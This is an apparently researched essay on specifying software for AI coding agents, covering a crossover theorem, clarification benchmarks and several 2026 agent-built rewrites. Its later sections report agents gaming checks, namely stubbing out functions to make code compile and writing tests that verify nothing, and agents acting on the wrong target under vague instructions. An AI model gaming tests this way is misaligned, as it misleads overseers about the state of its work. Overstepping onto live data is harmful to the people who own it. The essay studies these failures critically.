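An owner who relies on inference may have a definite wish and simply not state it. She may trust the reader's judgement, like a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment". Or she may have a preference that she discovers only when she sees the result, which is probably what would happen with cancelled orders. In all these cases a wrong guess is a failure, whereas if she is indifferent, any choice is acceptable. But the request reads the same either way, so a model cannot tell from the words "three months" whether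 the owner cares how it counts them.

A model's chance of writing the intended program falls quickly as the number of guesses grows. If each of the five open questions about the email has two possible answers, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible programs. Suppose the owner cares about all five, and a model has a 90 percent chance of guessing each answer correctly, independently of the others. It gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If she is indifferent about two of them, four of the 32 programs are acceptable, and the model succeeds 73 percent of the time. With 20 choices that matter, it succeeds 12 percent of the time.

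### The crossover theorem

Each choice the owner states removes a guess but makes her request longer. *Position* presents a theorem that, beyond some level of detail, a natural-language description can't be shorter than a formal one. It measures length in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The theorem uses four quantities.

- H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the exact program the owner has in mind. It is the average number of bits it takes to single out that program. With 32 equally likely programs, H(Y) = log₂ 32 = 5.
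- σ is the task specificity, the least information that the finished program must carry about Y to be acceptable with high probability. It is 0 if any program will do and H(Y) if only the exact one will. If the owner cares about two of the five choices, 8 of the 32 programs are acceptable, and σ = log₂(32/8) = 2.
- Δ_trans is the translation gap, the average number of extra bits it takes to describe a program in a language made for talking about everything. Formally, it is the sum of p_M(y) log₂(p_M(y)/p_NL(y)) over all programs y. Here p_M(y) is the probability that someone in this field wants y, and p_NL(y) is the probability that fits general language use. The gap is zero only if the two always agree.
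- R_formal is the redundancy of the formal language, meaning the bits that a formal text uses beyond H(Y).

A formal program settles every choice, including those nobody cares about, so its average length is always H(Y) + R_formal. For natural language, the three researchers state a minimum length of σ + Δ_trans. Natural language can therefore be shorter only when σ is below the threshold

σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans.

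For the email program, let H(Y) = 5, with invented values R_formal = 2 and Δ_trans = 4. The formal version takes 5 + 2 = 7 bits, and the threshold is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. If the owner cares about two choices, the English takes at least 2 + 4 = 6 bits and might be shorter. If she cares about four, it takes at least 8 bits, so the code is shorter. The theorem doesn't guarantee that English is shorter below the threshold, because real English has redundancy of its own.

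### Testing the bound

Suppose the owner cares about none of the choices, so any of the 32 programs will do. An empty description, which is 0 bits long, is then enough. But the stated minimum is 0 + 4 = 4 bits, so the bound is wrong at zero specificity.

The proof correctly shows that the description must carry at least σ bits about Y, but then mistakenly adds the whole translation gap. The gap is defined as the extra length needed to describe a complete program, and a description of only part of a program need not include all of it. The appendix proves a different result, about how the average gap grows when one language has to serve more varied fields, so it doesn't supply the missing step.

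The bound also fails between the extremes. Suppose the five choices are independent and each accounts for 0.8 of the 4 bits in the gap. Stating three of them in English then takes 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. The supposed minimum and the formal program are both 7 bits, so the English is shorter than the program at a level of specificity where the theorem rules that out. Stating four choices takes 7.2 bits, which is longer than the program.

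The argument holds at full specificity. The English has to describe the whole program, so the whole gap adds to its length, and it takes 9 bits, against 7 for the code. Code is shorter at full specificity whenever R_formal is smaller than Δ_trans. Since the English starts at zero bits and gets longer as the owner adds detail, there must then be a crossover where it becomes longer than the code, but the formula doesn't determine where.

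Even this assumes that a language designed for a field describes it more compactly than ordinary language does, which the researchers say they expect intuitively. That is easier to believe of musical notation than of COBOL, which spells out in words what other languages write in symbols.

### Context, learning and effort

The owner and her reader share much knowledge before she writes anything. If both know that the shop must not email people who have unsubscribed, her description needs no bits for that choice, though the Python still needs two lines for it. In the invented example, H(Y) falls from 5 to 4. The program stays 7 bits long, so its redundancy rises from 2 to 3 and the threshold stays at 3. But the specificity of her task falls by one bit, which may put it below the threshold. A model given the shop's policies and earlier emails has more of this shared information than one given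 only her sentence.

*Position* argues that the translation gap remains however capable models become. This is true as long as the language stays fixed, but people can change it. The owner could define "lapsed customer" once, with all five rules, and use the two words from then on, which would be a first step towards a small formal language of her own.

The theorem leaves out the effort of learning a formal language. This effort can eliminate the crossover, although the researchers think it should at most raise the threshold. If learning Python takes the equivalent of 3 bits and the owner wants a single program, the code takes 10 bits in total, while English takes at most 9. Spread over ten programs, the same learning adds only 0.3 bits to each. A shop owner who wants one email and a programmer who writes code every day can therefore both be right to choose differently.

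Repeated attempts, however, make the description longer, because each correction adds words. *Position* cites a 2023 collection of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, in which users' prompts grew longer from one attempt to the next. The prompts also came to include more terms that improved the pictures regardless of their meaning in ordinary English, such as "4k" and "artstation".

The theorem also assumes that length measures effort, which is doubtful. *Position* calculates that there are 2^1,500,000 possible colour pictures of 250 by 250 pixels, so picking out any one of them in an alphabet of 32 characters takes at least 300,000 characters, about as many as in a novel. That is correct, but a photographer can produce all 1.5 million bits by pressing a button. In the shop's case, the owner has to think just as hard about cancelled orders whether she writes an English sentence or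 a line of Python. Dijkstra's argument for formal symbols was about how easily people can check a text for nonsense, not about its length.

### How much asking helps

A model can replace some of its guesses with questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent got an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by a model that knew the full requirements. The agent then built the software alone, and succeeded only if the software passed every test.

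| | Requirements met (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Tasks passed (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Tasks passed (GLM-5.3 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 37.5% | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 82.7% | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 93.2% | 75% | 71% |

The first row probably overstates the harm of not asking. The tests require details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, and some clients would have accepted any reasonable choice. Even so, the difference between 49 and 75 percent shows how much information the agent still lacked after asking.

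Failures in these results also tended to fall together in the same tasks. The tasks had about five requirements each. If a model met each requirement independently 82.7 percent of the time, it would pass about 39 percent of tasks, but the actual rate was 49 percent. If a model's wrong guesses about the email also cluster, its chance of getting all five right is somewhat better than the 59 percent calculated by assuming independent guesses.

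The strongest of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks after asking questions. All nine models stopped asking early and started to build knowing the full details of only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Some also misunderstood what they had been told. When the researchers quizzed the models on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3 to 6 percent of the answers were wrong.

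Agents that could keep asking questions while they coded did much worse. Luna's pass rate was 26 percent instead of 49, and Flash's was 13 instead of 39. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. This complicates Breunig's view that writing the code raises questions nobody thought of beforehand. Those questions may still be good, but these two models, the cheapest in the study, were bad at using answers they received while coding.

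The simulated client could answer every question, unlike an owner who has never thought about cancelled orders. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Some of those that came up later may have been preferences the client hadn't formed yet. The tasks also left far more to ask about than the small calculations that Pickering and colleagues used, where questions helped less than worked examples.

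### Whether agents ask, and what

Li and colleagues told their agents to ask about anything unclear, so their results don't show how often an agent would notice a gap by itself. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, since it treats asking as one of several things an agent might do with a vague instruction. It tests five setups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of task based on real incidents in running and deploying software. The tasks vary in how clearly the instruction states its aim, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage the action could do.

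Vague instructions systematically led agents to overstep. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the instruction didn't make the target clear, as when someone says "delete the old database" and two databases fit that description. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect. This is worrying for anyone whose agent has access to live data, because a careful employee would hesitate more before deleting a database than before renaming a file.

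An agent that asked about everything would be safer but tiresome. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details in programming tasks are worth asking about. It finds that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the outcome, partly because they fill the model's context with answers it can't use. *ClarEval* (2026) therefore penalizes redundant questions when it tests agents on HumanEval problems with missing goals, missing premises or ambiguous terms.

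In the email example, the benefit of asking a question depends heavily on which detail it covers. If the model has a 90 percent chance of guessing each of the five details correctly, an answer about one of them raises its chance of getting everything right only from 59 to 66 percent. If the chance is instead 99 percent for four details and 60 percent for cancelled orders, the overall chance starts at almost the same level, 58 percent, but an answer about cancelled orders raises it to 96 percent. Choosing that question requires the model to identify its least reliable guess.

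### The same request in another language

Every description is also written in a particular human language. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, gave models the same programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They used 756 problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 from LeetCode and 288 from BigCodeBench, a set of tasks closer to everyday programming. They ran each problem five times, and native speakers of Japanese and Chinese checked the translations.

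The typical gap between a model's best and worst language ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the problems and the kind of model. Models didn't always do best in English. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 63.5 percent of the study's hardest AtCoder problems in Japanese and 50.3 percent in English, but on LeetCode's medium problems it solved 58.8 percent in Japanese and 73.1 percent in English.

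Models generally did best in the languages in which each source publishes its problems: Japanese and English for AtCoder, and English and Chinese for LeetCode. One possible reason is that their training data included the published wording but not the researchers' own translations. If so, the gaps between languages partly reflect familiarity with particular texts, and a shop owner who writes an original request in Japanese might see a smaller drop in performance than the gaps suggest.

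Translating a request by machine before giving it to a model is not a reliable remedy. Translation into English raised accuracy on LeetCode by about 6 points. On AtCoder it raised the accuracy of open models by 3.2 points but lowered that of closed models by 5.3. Languages also differ in what a writer must say. As *Position* notes, a writer can describe a nurse in English without giving a gender, but some languages don't allow this, so a translator has to add the gender or state that it is unspecified.

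AtCoder's problems are often written as short stories, which can mislead a model even when they include all the necessary information. In one, two people share a round cake cut into 16 pieces and want to eat A and B pieces, but neither may take two adjacent pieces. The answer is yes as long as neither wants more than eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program that also limited the uneaten pieces to eight, as if a third person were taking them. If each person wants three pieces, ten are left over, so the program wrongly answers no. Tokumasu and colleagues examined 50 of the model's failures on story problems and attributed 20 to the story.

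Most of the models in the study are now old, and the gaps may have narrowed since. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the newer ones, had gaps of at most 5.3 points on AtCoder but 15.6 to 18.7 points on LeetCode.

### Mixing prose with other ways of editing

Some parts of a task need exact detail and others don't, so *Position* recommends using natural language for the broad aims and formal or direct methods for the details. The cartokit system lets people do this with maps. They change a map through menus and sliders (direct manipulation), and cartokit updates the map's JavaScript program as they work. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a box for typing requests.

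A model turns each request into a list of the same small edits that the menus produce, such as "set the fill colour by this column". The software stops the model from producing an edit that isn't on the allowed list or that names a column the map doesn't have. Users can see in the menus what the model changed, and undo it.

Eighteen people who work with map data, mostly journalists, had up to 30 minutes with each of three tools to reproduce a map from the Washington Post. All 18 finished with the menus alone, in a median time of 5 minutes 17 seconds, and with the combined system, in a median time of 7 minutes 11 seconds. Only nine finished with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5, which required them to describe the map in prompts.

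When participants had both menus and prompts, they made 6.14 percent of their edits by prompt. Most already knew which menu to use, so describing the change in words seemed like an extra step. They used prompts mainly for tedious work, such as setting a row of colour thresholds ten percentage points apart or copying one layer's style to another. One participant asked for a map coloured by the Democratic lead and didn't notice that the plausible-looking result was coloured by total votes instead.

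This comparison favours cartokit, which only makes maps, and all the participants had used similar map or drawing software before. Coding agents have also improved. In July 2026 Ziegler and colleagues gave Claude Code their written descriptions of the three tasks. It completed two alone and needed two further prompts for the third, taking between 7 and 21 minutes. The researchers expect that far more people would have finished by prompting if they had used such an agent.

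The menus made full specification easy, because a person only has to recognize the right option instead of remembering a command or finding words for it. The crossover theorem doesn't account for this. The menus also taught people how to write prompts. Of the four near-beginners in JavaScript who finished with Copilot, three had used cartokit first, and several participants reused its terms and its way of breaking a map into parts. With natural language, people didn't need to learn JavaScript, but they still had to learn which descriptions worked.

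Adam Burke's notlob, the language presented in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, combines prose with code in another way. It revives literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea from the 1980s of writing a program as an essay with the code inside it. Part of the shop's program might look roughly like this:

```text
#Lapsed Customers
A cancelled order doesn't count, because the customer
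never received anything.

    def counts(order):
        return not order.cancelled

~example
    counts(Order(cancelled=True)) == False
```

The computer runs only the indented code, which can be in Python, Haskell or TypeScript. The line under `~example` is a test. The sentence at the top gives the reason for the rule, which neither the code nor the test contains. Burke recommends using prose mostly for such information. An agent that opens the file to change the rule sees all three. Notlob also builds a map of the names in a project, linking headings, functions and tests, so that an agent can look up where the program uses `counts`. Notlob can report a reference to a heading that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a sentence is true.

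Burke has published several example programs but no controlled evaluation. In one project, to recalculate the date of a poem attributed to Sappho, he wrote the specification himself and an agent wrote most of the code. The agent flagged an inconsistency in his sample code almost immediately, but it copied his misspelling of the city of Mytilene and didn't flag an assumption about the direction of a nearby mountain.

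The prose and the code can also stop matching. Burke had Claude critique his projects, and it found places where this had happened. If someone changed `counts` to include cancelled orders, the example above would fail, and the sentence beside it would explain why. When a rule appears only in a sentence, no example fails if the code breaks it. In a game that Burke built with an agent, the prose stated formal properties that the game depended on, but the agent never wrote tests for them.

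## Rewriting and regenerating whole programs in 2026

An existing program is the most complete description of what its replacement should do, because it defines the behavior in every case, including those nobody thought about. In 2026 several teams had agents write or replace programs of 100,000 lines or more. The teams gave some instructions in English, but the agents got most of their guidance from tests or old code.

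### A C compiler built against tests

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) described an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access, wrote a compiler for C, the language of Linux and much other basic software. His request, brief for such a large program, was for a compiler written from scratch in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It had to support several types of processor and be compatible with GCC, an established free C compiler. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents.

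Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Compilers are convenient to test because one can compile a C program that has a known correct output, run it and compare, and other people had already written large collections of such programs. Each agent wrote a small file to reserve a task, worked on that task, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and started another.

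The work of compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, picked at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow down the cause by recompiling some of them with GCC. Different agents could then work on different files.

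Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it could also build the database SQLite and the game Doom.

The compiler also had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because the code it generated for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Even with every optimization on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

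Breunig (2026), in *the spec driven development triangle*, was blunter about the compiler: "It didn't really work. But it was pretty cool." He thought the agents had stalled because they were making local fixes, when repairs to a large program have to suit its overall design. He also described two other projects that agents were building against existing tests, a TypeScript version of the command language Bash and a Rust version of Python. Both were still incomplete in March, and people were debating in 20-comment threads how to implement things that the tests had supposedly settled.

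Carlini and Breunig agree on most of the facts. Carlini wanted to find out what agents could just barely do, and a compiler that builds Linux was a success by that standard. Breunig asked whether specs and tests are enough to produce finished software, and this compiler wasn't finished. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

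Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and a newer model might well get past the point where it stalled. The project's other advantages are harder to reproduce, because few programs come with tests that other people have spent years writing, and even fewer have a finished competitor that can replace any part of them.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for testing and packaging them. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must write code to release each piece of memory the program no longer needs. Bun leaked memory and sometimes crashed because its code released a piece too early, twice or never. The language Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

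*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used agents to rewrite it in May. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. He estimates that without agents the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and says the team would never have done it that way.

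The agents worked from 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner wanted Rust that looked like a mechanical translation, with the same design and as few changes in behaviour as possible. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of data. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections.

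At first none of the code worked. Up to 64 agents at a time worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by having the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The agents then turned to Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each operating system. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the new version. The whole job took 11 days, 6,778 commits and about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The Rust version passed the entire suite before Sumner merged it, and he had not removed or skipped any tests.

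Even so, the team later found and fixed 19 regressions, cases where something that had worked in the Zig version no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program adds a file to a list inside an `assert`, a check that the result is as expected. Zig always runs the addition, but the agents translated the check as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds, so the released program never added the file. Elsewhere, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 in place of the original 2,048, so some large projects ran out of room for file names.

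Nineteen faults are few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But more than a million checks missed those 19 faults, even though the agents could consult the complete old program. Agents that have only a description have much less to consult.

### Mindstone's bug-for-bug copy

Mindstone, a company with a chief technology officer and four product engineers, depended on 86 services, small programs that called one another over a network. They totaled about 500,000 lines of Go, and nobody on the current team had written them. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how agents replaced the services, mostly in April 2026, with a single TypeScript program of about 231,000 lines.

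The team defined correct behaviour as whatever the old services did and told the agents to copy them, including their bugs. This simplifies the work because nobody has to decide whether a strange response is a mistake. The old services had no tests, so agents wrote some that captured how each service responded to requests, then ran the same tests on the new program.

The first set of tests was useless. The team had asked for high coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. If a service was supposed to request a user's details from another service, an agent's test would supply a fake reply and run the code, which raised coverage, but never check whether the service had made the request.

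The team deleted these tests and built software to record every message a service sends and everything it does to a database. Under the new rules, a test fails if it leaves any of this unchecked. Agents wrote about 7,500 tests this way, but some found a new shortcut. Tests may accept any value for something that varies, such as the current time, and these agents wrote tests that did so for values that don't vary. In one service, a script compared two identical runs and found that 57 of the 108 values the tests didn't check had stayed the same.

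Mindstone says the migration itself took about two weeks, whereas two AI models had estimated six to seven months for a human team. It also reports no regressions when it switched over, basing this on every new service having passed the same tests as the old one. Passing the same tests shows agreement only in the cases the tests cover, as Treude (2026) points out in *Disposable Implementations*, and a much larger test suite missed Bun's 19 regressions.

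### Rebuilding from records and specs

Treude separates a one-time replacement like Mindstone's from regeneration, in which a team routinely produces new implementations from preserved records instead of editing the old code. His closest example is an experiment published in October 2026, in which Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. The model worked from records of the module's purpose, the decisions behind it, how other code could call it, and the evaluations it had to pass. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations.

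The records were 805 lines long, 3.4 times the length of the module. That ratio slightly overstates the extra text regeneration requires, because 453 of the lines were evaluation code, and a team that keeps its code needs tests too. The other 352 lines are still about one and a half times the length of the module, a pattern similar to the one Gonzalez described in Symphony's spec. Someone has to keep those lines accurate, although they may be worth the effort because they record reasons that the code doesn't contain. One small module isn't enough to tell whether the ratio gets better or worse for larger programs.

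Di Santi, who used GeneXus as a precedent for leaving generated code unread, tried the idea with code that few people could read comfortably. He had GPT-5.6 Luna write programs in LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers use as a step between source code and the processor's instructions. The model generated ten programs from each of two fixed specs, one for pricing orders and one for authorisation, without seeing any earlier program or a version in another language.

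The pricing spec gives exact rules for discounts, tax and rounding. An order of $1,000 gets 5 percent off, but an order of $999.99 gets no discount. On a $2 order in California, tax at 7.25 percent comes to 14.5 cents. Under the spec, halves round to the nearest even number, so the customer pays 14 cents in tax instead of 15.

The authorisation spec determines who may read, change or approve what, from which network and at what hour. It has nine rules, two of which conflict on purpose. One lets Dave approve system settings from the company network between 8:00 and 18:00, and the other forbids him from approving them at all. Prohibitions take priority in the spec, so a correct program always denies Dave permission to approve system settings.

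| | Pricing | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the spec | about 73 lines | about 185 lines |
| Hand-picked and boundary cases | 9 | 12 |
| Invalid or unknown inputs | 4 | 8 |
| Random cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs that passed every case | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Di Santi presents this as evidence that the programs behave alike in the tested cases, and doesn't claim to have proved them correct. Ten runs per spec are also too few to rule out occasional failures. A model that got one program in five wrong would still produce ten good ones in a row about 11 percent of the time.

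The checks didn't cover everything in the specs. The authorisation spec calls for at least 14 hand-picked cases, but Di Santi's results list 12. Both specs require nearly every answer within a thousandth of a second, and he reports no speed measurements. The pricing spec also has gaps. It sets no upper limit on prices or quantities, so it doesn't determine what should happen when a total is too large for the program to store. It also leaves open whether "us-ca" should count as "US-CA", as Di Santi notes in one of his prompts.

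The model also received information that was not in the specs. The prompt for the authorisation programs includes detailed instructions for Apple computers, with a warning that using the Linux names for the input and output streams will stop the program from building. The warning looks like a lesson from an earlier failure, and the model could use it only because somebody had written it down.

For the random cases, the authorisation spec requires a separately written program to work out the right answers, and that program has to implement all nine rules. A team using this method would therefore still keep a program that does the same job as the generated one, though it could be slower and simpler. Di Santi replies that one checking program is easier to manage than a complete system. This may be true of a large system, but here the checking program repeats almost the whole task.

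Neither of Di Santi's programs stores data. Most business software does, and a regenerated version has to work with the records the old version saved. GeneXus could convert such records, but Di Santi says getting agents to do this reliably is a major open challenge. He also hasn't yet tested programs with many interacting parts.

It is hard to design an experiment that gives agents only a description. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) compares agents that rebuild software libraries from an ordinary developer's prompt with agents that also get requirements and an architecture. But even the agents without these documents get 30 percent of the tests and a contract naming modules they have to create, so they already know part of the design. The other 70 percent of the tests are kept hidden for grading.

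### What has to survive

Treude asks what must carry over from one implementation to the next for people to consider them the same system. He imagines a service with a safeguard for retrying failed transactions, which someone added after an incident but nobody documented or tested. For the shop, the safeguard might check whether a payment that seemed to fail had actually gone through, so that a retry wouldn't charge the customer twice. Agents that regenerate the service from its requirements and tests will leave the safeguard out, because neither covers it. The new version will still pass every check, so the team may not notice the loss until customers complain.

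Treude's service is invented, but old programs often contain such code. Treude builds on the writing of Chad Fowler, who gives a similar example in *The Phoenix Architecture*, an odd-looking condition that handles a rare case that caused an incident four years earlier. Fowler also argues in *Regenerative Software* that code has become "increasingly disposable" and that the hard part is now understanding and evaluating software. Together, these points mean that a team must find out what its code does before throwing it away.

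Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist who edited the report defining ALGOL 60, gave a deeper reason for concern in 1985, when he described programming as building a theory. As Treude summarizes him, the people who developed a program have the understanding needed to explain and extend it, and neither code nor documentation can fully convey that understanding. For example, the shop's programmer may know why cancelled orders don't count, and so can decide how to treat an order that the shop partly refunded. The rule and its reason can be written down, but no record can cover every new case that the programmer could judge.

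If Naur was right, agents can cause this problem even if nobody regenerates a program. Treude quotes Piccoli's argument that software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation" when an agent makes detailed design decisions without telling anyone. Neither the developer nor the agent acquires an understanding of the program.

Mindstone's experience supports Naur only in part. Nobody there had written the 86 services, so most of the theory had presumably left with the people who did. Agents still reproduced the services well enough to run the business. A faithful copy would have included a retry safeguard even if nobody knew why it was there. But copying a program takes less understanding than extending it, and Naur was concerned with people who have to extend programs.

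Before the rewrite, Mindstone also had agents read every service and report what it did. Each significant claim had to cite particular lines of code. A script rejected reports with missing or invalid citations, and models from three companies reviewed the reports that passed. In effect, the agents were trying to recover some of the theory from the code, which would be impossible if a team had deleted the code and kept only its own description.

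A team could regenerate a program but keep the old code, have agents search it for behaviour missing from the records, and add whatever turned out to matter. This would probably catch some forgotten safeguards, but somebody would have to decide which oddities were safeguards and which were bugs, a decision Mindstone avoided by copying both.

Treude also sees a risk in using the same tests to guide agents and to approve their work, since an agent may satisfy the tests without doing the job properly. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark for reviving and rebuilding software, hides its final checks from the agents and records whether they changed the software's own tests. But hidden tests can't detect the loss of a safeguard that the test writer didn't know about.

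Treude cites four factors from a talk by Kanat-Alexander that affect whether replacing software is worth the risk: the harm a failure would do, the number of people and systems that depend on the software, the cost of a rewrite, and the cost of maintenance. Agents mainly reduce the cost of the rewrite. A payment service that a hundred other systems use is therefore still a poor candidate for casual replacement, even if an agent can write a new one in an afternoon.

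### Does anyone need to read the code?

In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026), who founded InfluxData, the maker of the database InfluxDB, expects agents to write most software and people to review what it does without reading the code. His main evidence is Bun, whose Rust version came out in August and runs on millions of developers' machines. Some people object that the agents had an old version to compare against. Dix thinks this objection understates the achievement, because anyone who can build a good way to verify a program can have agents keep improving the program until it works.

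Dix also had Fable add two features to a copy of InfluxDB. He worked out the requirements and the rough design, then supervised. One took 14 hours. The other, which sends data from scattered databases to a central one, took 28 hours, and a few months later it was still running on test equipment. Neither has shipped, and Dix doesn't consider them ready for production, so they are better evidence about prototypes than about finished products.

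Bun is also a less clear example of unread code than Dix suggests. Sumner read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig, though not a million lines, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He chose a mechanical translation partly so that his team could still maintain the result. After the merge, agents proposed fixes for faults that automatic testing had found, and people reviewed them.

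Di Santi goes further than Dix and asks why generated code should be written in a language designed for people if developers never read it. He argues that tangled structure and missing comments no longer matter when only machines read the code. Teams would instead have to deal with "specification debt", such as outdated assumptions in the spec or checks too weak to catch mistakes. He accepts that in some fields people will still need to maintain code, or the law will require it.

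In a July 2025 article cited by Treude, Böckeler argued instead that code still matters when faults are hard to detect and have serious consequences. The Lovable applications that exposed users' data meet both conditions. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies and Srinivasan, 2026) also rejects the claim that developers no longer need to read code, at least for a family of optimization tasks that use tabular data.

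In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) recommends writing some code by hand, even though agents write the vast majority of his. He finds that he pays less attention when he only reads and approves changes, and that English is too imprecise for working out an algorithm. He compares agents to new interns who have read part of the code and received a vague description of what to change, and thinks people are wrong to treat them as compilers.

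Turnbull once mentioned offhand that a program should keep some information in the user's browser, although everything else went into a database. The agent preserved this mistake so carefully that it probably tripled the amount of code. He discovered the problem by looking at the code and improved the design by deleting some of it. Testing what the program did might never have revealed the problem, because a program can work correctly with far more code than it needs.

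Extra code makes more work for agents too. Treude reports an informal experiment in which Edwards-Alexander refactored a 17,000-line Rust file that an agent had written, improving its structure without changing what it did. Afterwards, an agent needed 83 percent fewer input tokens to make the same change. The experiment covered only one file, but a reduction is to be expected, because an agent can find the relevant part of well-organized code without reading as much of the rest.

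This result is a bigger problem for Dix than for Di Santi. Dix's agents keep improving the same code, so its disorder hinders every change. Di Santi's agents would start again from the spec, so the structure of the old code wouldn't matter, but the whole new program would need checking. The experiment also doesn't show that people have to tidy the code themselves, and Carlini gave one of his agents the job of merging duplicate code.

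People still need to read some of the tests, which are also code. Sumner checked by hand that Bun's tests were really running. At Mindstone, no person wrote any of the new program, but the team had to look closely at its first tests to discover that they were empty. Until then, coverage had been rising and one service after another had passed.
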